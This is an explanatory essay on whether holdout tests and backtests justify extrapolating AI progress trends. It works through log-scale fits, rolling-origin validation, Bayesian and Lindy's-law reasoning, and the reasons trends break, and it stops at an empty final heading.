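# When does holdout success justify trusting extrapolation of AI progress trends?

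## What is a holdout test of a trend?

A holdout test checks a prediction rule against data that played no part in making the rule. The analyst fits the rule to some of the observations and scores its predictions on the rest. Machine-learning researchers have used holdout tests for decades, and forecasters in economics and business use versions of them too. Researchers who study AI progress plot a measure such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model) against time, fit a curve, and extend it into the future. To defend the extension, they can argue that the same method, applied to the data available a few years ago, would have predicted what has happened since. The strength of this argument depends on what a holdout test measures, and on conditions that a series of yearly figures may not meet.

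### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Many measures of AI progress grow exponentially. A quantity that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and on an ordinary graph it looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024, and steady doubling makes a straight line.

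Base-2 logarithms make the arithmetic easy, because the base-2 logarithm of a number counts the doublings it takes to get there from 1. The logarithm of 8 is 3. Suppose an analyst fits the line

$$\log_2 y = a + b\,t$$

to a quantity $y$ measured at times $t$ in years. The slope $b$ is then the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, is $1/b$ years. A slope of 2 means a doubling every six months; a slope of 0.5 means one every two years. (With base-10 logarithms the doubling time is $0.301/b$.) Anyone who extends such a line is betting that the doubling time will stay what it was.

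### One test, worked by hand

An invented series gives the training compute of each year's largest AI model as a multiple of the first year's figure. Over seven years, the values are 1, 2, 8, 8, 16, 32 and 128. Their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7.

The analyst first picks a cutoff, the date that separates the data for fitting from the data held out. Say it falls at the end of year 5, which leaves years 6 and 7 for the test. The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical misses. Its slope is

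$$b = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)(\log_2 y-\overline{\log_2 y})}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2},$$

where a bar marks an average. The average year is 3, so the five years lie at distances −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from it. The top of the fraction comes to 10 and so does the bottom. The slope is therefore 1, a doubling time of exactly one year. The line passes through the average point, a logarithm of 2.2 in year 3, and climbs by 1 a year from there, which gives 5.2 for year 6 and 6.2 for year 7. In the original units the predictions are about 36.8 and 73.5.

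The true values were 32 and 128, with logarithms 5 and 7. The curve was 0.2 doublings too high in year 6 and 0.8 too low in year 7, an average miss of 0.5 doublings, or a factor of about 1.4. Scoring on the logarithmic scale matters because the misses in original units are 4.8 and 54.5, so a score in those units would depend almost entirely on year 7.

Whether an error of half a doubling is good depends on how well a simpler forecast does. The simplest is "no change", which repeats the last fitted value, 16, for both held-out years. It misses by 1 doubling and then by 3, an average of 2, so the fitted curve has a quarter of its error. If the quantity were instead a country's population, doubling every 35 years, "no change" would miss by an average of about 0.04 doublings over two years, and a curve with an error of half a doubling would do far worse.

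A stronger baseline is to assume that the series keeps doubling every year, as it did between years 4 and 5. This predicts 32 and 64, which miss by 0 and 1. The average miss is 0.5, the same as for the fitted curve. So the test supports the claim that growth continued, but fitting a line through all five years was no more accurate than extrapolating from the last two.

The same problem has arisen in large contests. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a challenge in which hundreds of researchers submitted thousands of entries over five months to predict how people's lives would turn out, using data gathered six years before the outcomes. The organisers scored the entries on held-out cases. The winner did hardly better than a simple baseline, and its predictions stayed close to the average outcome. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would have known which entry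 was best, but not how poorly it predicted.

### Moving the cutoff

The result of a test with a single cutoff depends a lot on luck. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) points out that a series may contain outliers or sudden shifts in level, and a poor forecasting method can beat a better one only because of where these fall. The remedy is to repeat the test with different cutoffs. In expanding-window validation, the analyst fits the curve to the first few observations, predicts what comes next and records the error, then moves the cutoff forward by one observation and repeats these steps until the data run out. On the invented series, starting with three years and always predicting one year ahead gives four tests instead of one, with errors measured in doublings.

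| Years fitted | Fitted doubling time | Prediction for next year | True value | Error of curve | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8 months | 20.2 | 8 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1–4 | 10.9 months | 22.6 | 16 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1–5 | 12 months | 36.8 | 32 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1–6 | 12.4 months | 67.0 | 128 | 0.93 | 2 |

The curve's average error is 0.74, against 1.0 for "no change", which is a much smaller lead than the single split suggested. Part of the difference comes from lead time, which is how far past the last fitted point a prediction reaches. "No change" gets worse quickly as lead time grows, and the single split included a prediction two years ahead. Repeating the latest year's growth also gives an average error of 1.0, so on this longer record the line through all the points does have a small advantage. The table also shows how much a single cutoff can mislead, since the curve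 is accurate to within 15 per cent in the third row but wrong by a factor of 2.5 in the first.

*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) notes that practitioners also call this method time series cross-validation or a time series split. Another name is "rolling origin", where the origin is the cutoff. Some analysts drop the oldest observation each time they add a new one, which keeps the window at a fixed length. That makes sense when old data are no longer relevant, but it leaves fewer points for each fit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has used expanding windows, which keep the old observations, to compare candidate curves.

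Tashman complained in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000) that researchers had never formally analysed these decisions, which made studies of forecasting accuracy hard to replicate and compare. A software manual page, *Evaluating forecast models*, recommends holding out a period at least as long as the longest forecast needed. By that rule, an analyst who wants to predict AI progress five years out should hold out at least five years, which leaves almost nothing to fit if the trend has only six or seven years of history.

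### Backtests and real-time forecasts

The worked example is a backtest, which is a holdout test on past data whose outcomes the analyst could already know. The analyst had all seven values but acted as if they knew only the first five. A real-time forecast, by contrast, is a prediction published before the outcome existed.

A backtest and a real-time forecast can use identical arithmetic, but the forecast is harder to get right by accident. An analyst who holds out years 6 and 7 in a backtest may still know what happened in them, and that knowledge can influence the choice of curve or measure of progress even if the analyst doesn't intend to cheat. A smaller difference is that a backtest usually uses today's figures for past years, which may include later corrections and cases that nobody knew about at the time.

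A five-year real-time forecast takes five years to score, so most of the evidence for AI trends comes from backtests.

### Why holdouts work in machine learning

The prestige of the holdout test comes largely from machine learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls splitting the data the field's "one simple trick". The first holdout test may have been one by Woody Bledsoe, who worked on recognising letters by machine. Around 1960 he had a set of handwritten characters from 50 people. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, he used the characters from 40 of them to build the recogniser and those from the other 10 to test it.

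The justification is a piece of probability theory. Suppose that every case, whether held out or still to come, is an independent draw from one and the same distribution, like balls from a single well-mixed urn. Suppose too that nobody used the held-out cases in choosing the prediction rule. The average error on the held-out cases is then an unbiased estimate of the average error on all future cases, and a result known as Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. In the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give in their lecture notes, for errors that lie between 0 and 1,

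$$P\big(|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

$\hat R$ is the average error on $n$ held-out cases, $R$ is the true average error on future cases, and $\varepsilon$ is any chosen gap between the two. The chance of a gap at least that large falls exponentially as $n$ grows. With 1,000 cases, the chance that $\hat R$ and $R$ differ by five percentage points or more is below 1.4 per cent.

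How the rule was produced does not matter. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) stresses that the holdout bound on a rule's error depends on neither the learning algorithm nor the training data, which is why it is tighter than guarantees that must cover every rule the algorithm might have produced. A researcher can estimate how well a rule will do even if it is too complicated to analyse, provided new cases come from the same distribution as the holdout cases.

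It takes work to ensure that training and test data come from the same source. In the data behind MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, the original training examples came from Census Bureau employees and the test examples from high school students, so the creators of MNIST mixed the two groups before splitting them again. More recently, researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by the same procedure as the old ones. Every image classifier they tried was substantially less accurate on the new images, though the classifiers that did better on the old images still did better on the new ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* concludes that holdout success is evidence that a model will do well on more data from the same source, but is little evidence of how it will do on data from anywhere else.

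### What fails when the data are a time series

A trend in AI progress breaks the urn picture in several ways at once.

The plainest difference between a holdout test of a trend and one in machine learning is the order of the data. In machine learning, the held-out cases stand in for the future because they come from the same pool, whereas in a time series they come after the fitted data and before the future being predicted. Suppose an analyst fits a curve to years 1–5, tests it successfully on years 6 and 7, then refits it to all seven years and predicts year 9. That prediction is untested. Trusting it means assuming that year 9 will relate to years 1–7 much as year 7 related to years 1–5, which past data alone cannot settle.

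There are also few held-out points. With 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's bound limits the gap between the two error rates to 0.014 for 10,000 cases and 0.43 for 10. For the two held-out years of the invented series, the limit is 0.96. The largest possible gap is 1, so the bound would be almost useless even if the years were perfect independent draws.

The errors in a holdout test are not independent. This year's largest training run uses much of the same hardware, money and know-how as last year's, so if one year lies above the trend line, the next probably will too. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, ten errors estimate the average error about as precisely as two independent ones would. Expanding-window validation does not solve this, because its successive fits share most of their data.

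The last failure is the most serious. Independent draws from one distribution require that the distribution not change, but a nonstationary series is one whose statistical behaviour, such as its average or its growth rate, changes over time. Any growing quantity is nonstationary simply because its average rises, and an analyst can often get round that by looking at growth instead of level. In the invented series the yearly growth, in doublings, was 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2, which could well be random variation around a fixed average. If it is, extending the line is reasonable. Extending the line becomes unreliable if the average growth shifts permanently, perhaps because money runs short or a new technique arrives, and two held-out years from before the shift will not show it.

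Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, measured how much nonstationarity matters to the choice of test by comparing eleven methods of estimating a forecasting rule's error on 62 real series. They applied each method to the first 70 per cent of a series, then compared its estimate with the rule's actual error on the last 30 per cent, which stood in for the future. Ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data, splits them into equal parts and holds out each part in turn, had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series. On the 31 nonstationary series it was among the worst, and plain holdout and holdout repeated at random dates ranked best. Cross-validation also tended to underestimate the error, while the methods that preserved time order tended to overestimate it.

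So for a trend that may change, holding out the latest data is the right kind of test. This result is comparative, though, and comes from easier conditions than AI forecasters face. Most of the series had thousands of half-hourly, hourly or daily values, and the task was always to predict the next one. An AI trend may have a few dozen points, and people want to know where it will be several years ahead.

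In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) prove forecasting guarantees for nonstationary series, whose distribution can change over time. Their bounds include an extra term, the discrepancy, to account for that change, and they show how to estimate it from data under some assumptions. When a trend has a short history, an argument based on these bounds depends mostly on those assumptions.

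## How much does a passed test say about the future?

Suppose a curve has passed its holdout test and someone wants to use it to forecast the next five years. Hypothesis A is that the trend is real and lasts through those five years. Hypothesis B is that the trend is real but breaks during them. Hypothesis C is that the curve was never right and fitted the early data by luck. Anyone who relies on the forecast is assuming A.

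Bayes' rule shows how far a passed test should move that bet. The analyst gives each hypothesis a probability before the test (a prior), multiplies it by the chance of passing if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Let the priors be 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for C. During the test years the world looks the same under A and B, so the chance of passing is the same for both, say 0.8, since even a good curve can miss in a noisy year. Under C it is 0.1. Then

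$$P(A \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.32}{0.59} \approx 0.54.$$

| Hypothesis | Before the test | After one pass | After two passes | After one fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the trend lasts | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| B: it breaks after the test | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| C: it was never right | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

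The test was worth running, because a fail would have halved the probability of A, and a pass nearly eliminates C. But the pass raises the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 4 to 3. More passes hardly help, even if the tests are independent, which successive tests on one series usually aren't. Even with C ruled out, the probability of A can't rise above 4/7, or about 0.57. The figures are invented, but the ratio would stay fixed for any priors, provided that A and B give the same chance of passing.

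That proviso can fail if a break gives early warning. People often worry that growth follows a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. At 10 per cent of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 10 per cent, or about 0.15 doublings, below the exponential it started on. The invented series in the previous section often missed its own trend line by half a doubling, and the logistic curve doesn't fall that far behind until it reaches 29 per cent of its ceiling, when fewer than two doublings remain. So a test can separate this kind of B from A, but only shortly before growth levels off.

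### Emeralds, swans and severe tests

Philosophers call a pure form of this problem the new riddle of induction. Nelson Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Before that date, every green emerald examined is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two claims disagree only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet. Similarly, "compute doubles every year" and "compute doubles every year until 2029 and every four years after that" fit the data up to 2029 equally well and disagree only about later years.

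Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the starting vocabulary. If "bleen" means blue if observed before the date and otherwise green, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". So the reason for preferring "green" has to come from something other than the observed emeralds. That reason is easy to find for emeralds, since their colour comes from traces of chromium or vanadium and no known process ties it to the date of inspection. A growth trend is harder to defend this way, because money, electricity and chips could each run short at some date. Hypothesis B is therefore much more reasonable for compute than "grue" is for emeralds.

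*Severe Testing* (2025), by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, supports a similar conclusion without using priors. For data to warrant a claim, the claim must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. If the claim that the curve was right during the test years is false, C is true and the curve would fail nine times in ten, so the test of that claim is severe. The claim that the trend will last another five years is also false under B, where the curve would fail only two times in ten. The same result is therefore good evidence that the curve was right during the test years, but poor evidence that the trend will last, which is the claim forecasters care about.

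Mayo also names a fallacy that holdout tests invite, "non-exhaustive contrastivism", which means taking data as good evidence for a hypothesis because they fit it much better than one rival, when other rivals remain. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so by that comparison it gives infinitely more support to "90 per cent of swans are white". But it hardly tests whether the share is 90 per cent or 30. Tests of a trend usually use "no change" as the rival. A curve can beat that baseline by an enormous margin, but the margin has no bearing on whether growth will slow in three years.

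Mayo holds that data can still support a hypothesis built from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives her example of a teacher who averages a class's test scores and then claims that the result is the class average. The teacher built the claim from the data, but it could hardly be false. An analyst can likewise establish a claim such as "Compute doubled about once a year between 2019 and 2026" without holding out any data. The difficulty begins when the analyst extends the claim to future years.

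### Does it matter that the data came later?

Much of the appeal of a holdout test comes from the feeling that a successful prediction counts for more than a good fit. Philosophers have debated this since the nineteenth century as the question of prediction versus accommodation, which means building a theory to fit data already in hand. William Whewell thought a theory that predicted something surprising could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason adds the weight.

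Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to the risk of overfitting. Data contain noise, and a theorist who has all the data in hand may build a theory that fits the noise. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this. In their example, two scientists work with the same data. Annie Accommodator sees all of it before she proposes a theory, while Penny Predictor sees only the first part, proposes a theory and then predicts the rest accurately.

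Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust depends on what else an outsider knows. If the outsider can inspect both theories, a standard formula, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how accurately each will predict. In the form the encyclopedia entry gives, the score is

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter costs a point because it gives the curve more freedom to chase noise. Once the outsider has both scores, it no longer matters who predicted and who accommodated. If the theories or the methods behind them are unknown, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

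Someone who backtests a trend in AI progress has usually seen all the data, like Annie, and only imitates Penny by fitting the curve to the first part. But they normally publish the curve, so outsiders can inspect it, and it is often a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with only a slope and an intercept to adjust, which leaves little room to overfit. So unless the analyst tried many curves or many ways of measuring progress before settling on one, predicting the last two years adds less evidence than it seems to beyond a good fit to all the years. Overfitting is one way C could be true, but ruling it out doesn't help decide between A and B. Prediction can even have a drawback. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated when the theorist built the theory to fit them than when the theorist predicted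 them.

### The term that nobody can measure

The guarantees that Kuznetsov and Mohri proved for changing series put the gap between A and B into a single term. Let $e_t$ be the forecasting rule's error at time $t$ and let $q_t$ be the weight the analyst gives to that error, with the weights summing to 1. Then, with a probability that the analyst can choose, such as 95 per cent,

$$\mathbb{E}[e_{T+1}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\, e_t \;+\; \text{sampling term} \;+\; \text{disc}(q).$$

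The left side is the expected error at the next step, given everything up to time $T$. The sum on the right is the weighted average of past errors, which a test measures. The sampling term accounts for chance and shrinks as the number of observations grows. For one rule fixed in advance, with errors between 0 and 1 and equal weights, it is 0.77 for ten observations and 0.24 for a hundred at 95 per cent confidence. These values are larger than the allowances in the previous section partly because the bound does not require independent errors.

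The discrepancy, $\text{disc}(q)$, is the largest amount by which the expected next error could exceed the weighted average of expected past errors, across all the rules the analyst is choosing from. It is zero if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If conditions have been changing, the analyst can often reduce it by giving recent observations more weight, but this increases the sampling term. Putting all the weight on the last five points makes that term as large as if there were only five points.

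To estimate the discrepancy, Kuznetsov and Mohri split it into two pieces. One compares the recent past, meaning the last $s$ observations, with the whole weighted history. An analyst can calculate this from the data. The other compares the future with the recent past, and here they state plainly that estimation is impossible without further assumptions, since nobody has observed the next value. Their assumption is that the distribution does not change drastically from one step to the next on average. If $\gamma$ is the largest change in a single step, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap at all), and errors lie between 0 and 1, the second piece is at most

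$$\frac{s+1}{2}\,\gamma.$$

With $s = 5$ and a slow drift of $\gamma = 0.02$, this comes to 0.06, a small addition to the forecast error. For a forecast 20 steps ahead instead of one, the same reasoning gives 0.44, because the drift accumulates over 19 more steps. If the process breaks suddenly and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the bound for one step ahead is about 3, which is useless because errors can't exceed 1.

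A passed holdout test tells us about the first piece, because it shows that a curve fitted to older data still worked on newer data. Under Hypothesis B, the second piece will be large. A better proof could not remove the assumption about $\gamma$. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite an earlier result for yes-or-no predictions in which the lowest achievable error rises with the speed of drift.

### What a long life is worth

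Hypothesis B is a family of hypotheses, one for each year in which the trend might break, and each year without a break rules one out. So even if a passed test can't distinguish A from the versions of B with a later break, the age of a trend might help us estimate how soon to expect a break.

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the simplest version in the early nineteenth century, with an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Suppose a trend has the same chance $p$ of surviving each year, nobody knows what $p$ is, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After the trend has survived $k$ years, Bayes' rule gives each value of $p$ a weight proportional to $p^k$, because that is the chance of surviving $k$ years in a row. The chance of surviving $h$ more is then

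$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,k+h}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,k}\,dp} = \frac{k+1}{k+h+1}.$$

A trend that has held for seven years has an 8/9 chance of holding for one more year, an 8/10 chance of holding for two more and an 8/18 chance of holding for ten more. These chances don't depend on whether the analyst held out any of the data. If the analyst fits the trend to five years and it then holds for two test years, the chance that it lasts another five years rises from 6/11 (55 per cent) to 8/13 (62 per cent). The chance would rise by the same amount if the analyst had never set those two years aside, as long as the trend held in them.

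The idea is popularly called Lindy's law or the Lindy effect, a name Benoît Mandelbrot took from an anecdote about comedians' careers. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) connects it to Laplace's urn. If time is continuous and the chance of a break per unit of time is constant but unknown, uncertainty about that chance leads, in the long run, to a rule in which something of age $t_0$ survives to age $t$ with probability $t_0/t$. This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, and its median remaining life equals the current age. The odds of lasting at least $h$ more years are $t_0$ to $h$. For a seven-year-old trend and a horizon of five and a quarter years, this rule gives the 4-to-3 odds of A over B in the invented example.

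Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, responds to the slogan that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Alexander accepts that this is true, but objects that people tend to place the bend at the moment they happen to be looking. His examples include United Nations projections that kept forecasting an end to falling birth rates, and a Wharton team's curve that predicted a levelling-off in the length of tasks AI models can do. He proposes Lindy's law as the default for someone who doesn't understand the process at all. He dates the era of scaling up AI models from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and calculates a 22 per cent chance ($1 - 7/9$) that it ends within two years. Laplace's formula gives similar results, 20 per cent with yearly steps and 22 per cent with monthly steps.

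Alexander gives the example of a geyser. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, a passer-by would be very unlucky to have arrived in the final hour of the wait, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. Richard Gott, whose work Ord discusses, made the same argument about Broadway plays. If we observe something at a random point in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that the point falls in the middle 95 per cent, in which case its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Of the 44 plays running when Gott's paper came out, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his limits. For a seven-year-old trend the limits are about two months and 273 years, an interval so wide that it isn't hard to be right.

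### Choosing the clock and the company

AI progress has no clear start date, unlike the geyser, which has a sign with a date on it. The choice of start date matters a lot, and Alexander concedes that people date the scaling era from 2019 somewhat arbitrarily. An analyst could instead start in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or in 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through problems step by step.

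| Start of the clock | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years | Ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 26% | 42% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 83% |

Someone who thinks the growth rate changed in 2024 should use the bottom row, because Alexander's principle is to measure a trend's age from its last change of shape. Applying the law therefore requires deciding when the last break happened, which in a short, noisy series can be almost as hard as predicting the next one. In this table, an "end" means any lasting change in growth rate, so the trend would also end if AI sped up its own development, a possibility Alexander mentions.

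The law has incompatible versions. Alexander first says that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it has already, then uses the median. Ord shows that these can't both hold, because the average remaining life in the median version is infinite. The median version gives a 22 per cent probability that a seven-year trend ends within two years. If the average remaining life always equals the current age, as in Mandelbrot's version, the survival chance is $(t_0/t)^2$ and the probability is 40 per cent. In a third version, a trend's robustness drifts at random and the trend ends when its robustness falls below a threshold. The survival chance is then $(t_0/t)^{1/2}$ and the probability is 12 per cent. The 22 per cent figure therefore depends on an assumption about how trends end, and Alexander says he doesn't know what the Pareto assumption means for AI.

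Each version also needs a reference class, the group of things whose lifetimes the trend is supposed to resemble. The blog post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* lists "How do you define the thing?" among the obvious questions for anyone who wants to predict with Lindy's law. In Alexander's history of the airspeed record, each of three or four generations of engine improved until it reached its limits and gave way to a better one. The trend for each type of engine was short, but the trend in the record continued through several of these endings. Likewise, growth from enlarging AI models may end while growth in what AI can do overall continues. Ord points out that Lindy's law holds for radioactive isotopes as a group, because the ones that have lasted longest tend to be the stable ones. It fails for any single isotope, whose atoms are as likely to decay tomorrow as they were on any day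 a million years ago.

A reference class of famous trends is also biased, because a trend that breaks after two years rarely becomes famous. Alexander's examples of trends that continued past the point where people forecast they would end are good evidence that such forecasts can be premature, but they don't show how often forecasts of a break turn out right. The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is doubtful for similar reasons. A walker may come upon a geyser at any time, but people ask whether a trend will last when it has just produced something startling or seems to be faltering.

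Ord finds that the law can hold even if the chance of a break rises over time. If that chance grows in proportion to the trend's age and only its scale is unknown, the long-run survival curve is again $(t_0/t)^2$, and the estimate for two years is again 40 per cent. But if the chance rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age, the law no longer holds. Some growth trends may be of this type, because exponential growth towards a fixed limit uses up the remaining doublings at a steady rate. Suppose spending on the largest AI model doubles every year and has reached 1/64 of the most that anyone would ever pay. Only six doublings remain, so the trend cannot last seven more years, whatever its age. If it had already lasted seven years, Laplace's formula would put the chance of seven more at 53 per cent.

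Ord's discussion of human lifespans shows how a rule can be wrong in this way and still have a good record. If someone used the Lindy estimate, guessing every year that each person would live as many more years as they had already lived, half of the guesses would necessarily be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of lifespans. The guesses would still be terrible, giving a 7-year-old seven more years and an 80-year-old eighty. Life tables do far better because they record how long people lived. Any further knowledge about a thing should likewise replace the Lindy estimate, which works best when only the thing's age is known.

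### Who has to explain what

Alexander would agree with that last point. He thinks the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it, and that Lindy's law is for people who don't. He therefore argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level must justify this. If they claim to understand the process, they should set out their calculations, including the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and say where existing forecasts that include these factors went wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, they should explain why they don't use Lindy's law by default.

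This is a fair demand of someone who says that the trend will break next year, because forecasting a break at a given date is a strong claim and "all exponentials end" does not support the date. It is a weaker reply to someone who just declines to trust the extrapolation, since that person is only giving B a substantial probability and doesn't need to know when the break will come or what will cause it. Over long horizons, the black-box default also supports them. If the trend is seven years old, as Alexander counts it, the default puts the chance that it ends within ten years at 59 per cent. Someone who extends the trend by a decade and calls the result likely is therefore going against Lindy's law, and needs to explain why as much as the sceptic does.

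An explanation can distinguish between two hypotheses that fit the data equally well, which a holdout test can't do. Epidemics are the standard example. Early on, cases double at regular intervals, and a curve fitted to the first few weeks will pass a test on the next few. While cases are still doubling, someone who knows that each patient infects 2.5 others when nobody is immune can use the simplest theory of epidemics to calculate that the number of infected people will start to fall once 60 per cent of the population has caught the disease. Alexander thinks that forecasters have part of such an explanation for AI. They know how data centres work and what they cost to build, but they are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data, and they don't know why greater scale has kept producing better AI models.

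## Why do trends that passed their tests break?

Explaining a trend means identifying what keeps it going, and any of those causes can stop. Statisticians use the terms "structural break" and "regime change" for a lasting change in the process behind a series, such as a new growth rate. Breaks happen in several ways, some much easier to foresee than others.

### Drivers that run out and drivers that take over

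Many trends have several drivers, and on a logarithmic scale their contributions add. Suppose the training compute of the largest AI models grows by 2 doublings a year, of which 1.5 come from bigger budgets and 0.5 from cheaper chips. If budgets stop growing, the trend drops to 0.5 doublings a year, and the doubling time goes from six months to two years. This split can't be seen in the total alone, so a curve fitted to the total can pass every holdout test until budgets stop growing.

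A trend can also break when something holding it back weakens. The Earth has warmed by about 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s, while aerosols, fine particles that come partly from burning fuel, have offset some of the warming. *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) reports that the human push on the climate grew by 0.6 watts per square metre in the 2010s, against 0.4 in the 2000s, mainly because aerosol cooling declined. Foster and Rahmstorf call this the leading hypothesis for a recent speed-up in warming, but don't regard it as settled.

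As with the engines behind the airspeed record, a new driver may take over when an old one runs out, and a row of S-curves can then look like a single exponential. Imagine a series of technologies. Each begins by doubling its output twice a year, levels off at 16 times the ceiling of the one before, and reaches half its ceiling four years after its predecessor did. Their combined output in year $t$ is

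$$y(t) = \sum_i \frac{16^i}{1 + 2^{-2(t-4i)}}.$$

The total alternates between growing by about 0.84 doublings a year for two years and by 1.16 for the next two. It stays within 0.17 doublings of a straight line, a deviation too small to notice in a series as noisy as the invented one from the first section. Yet each individual technology is levelling off half the time.

Now suppose that the latest technology reaches half its ceiling in year 0 and no successor comes. The total is only 0.16 doublings below the old path in year 0 and 0.38 below it in year 1. By year 2 it is a full doubling below and can grow by only another 6 per cent. A holdout test that ended in year 0 would have gone well. It would have confirmed that earlier replacements arrived on time, but twelve yearly figures contain only about three replacements, and the next one depends on a technology that may not exist yet.

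### When people react

People can also break a pattern by acting on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument about the Phillips curve, the tendency of output and employment to be high when inflation is high. In his example the pattern comes from confusion. A seller who sees the price of their product rise can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising together, so they produce somewhat more in case it is the former. The result is

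$$\text{output} = \text{normal output} + \theta\beta\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}), \qquad \theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly sellers respond to a price they think is better, $\tau^2$ is how much prices vary between markets, and $\sigma^2$ is how much the general price level varies around what people expected.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the variances are equal, so that $\theta$ is 0.5, and people expect 2 per cent inflation. In years when inflation turns out to be 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above normal. An economist who fits a curve to such data will find a steady relationship, and it will pass holdout tests as long as policy stays the same. If the government then holds inflation at 4 per cent to keep the extra output, people come to expect 4 per cent and output returns to normal. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic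 and triples $\sigma^2$, $\theta$ falls to 0.25, and an inflation surprise of the same size raises output by half as much as before.

Lucas granted that economists' equations forecast well in the short term, and noted that forecasters kept refitting them and shifting them to match recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy, because people's behavior depends partly on what policy they expect. For example, earlier economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms thought it permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit firms expected to last a year at a time, with gaps of about five years, would have roughly 4.5 times the effect, since firms would hurry to invest while it lasted.

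How quickly people react is an empirical question. Olivier Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* examines what happened after the US Federal Reserve abruptly changed its policy in October 1979 to bring inflation down. The change had a substantial direct effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates, but there was little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982. The Phillips curve could therefore have kept passing holdout tests for a couple of years after the policy that produced it had ended. Forecasts of AI progress could also provoke reactions, if they persuade investors to spend more or governments to restrict the largest training runs.

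### When the instrument changes

Sometimes a trend breaks because the measurement changes, even though the underlying process doesn't. Foster and Rahmstorf estimate a separate warming rate for each decade since 1895, and find a high rate before 1945 and a low one after. They attribute this to sea temperature measurements that probably ran too warm during the Second World War. Temporarily high readings make the slope before them too steep and the slope after them too flat, so one error looks like two changes of trend. An AI trend can break in a similar way if a benchmark's maintainers replace easy questions with harder ones.

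### Jumps and bends

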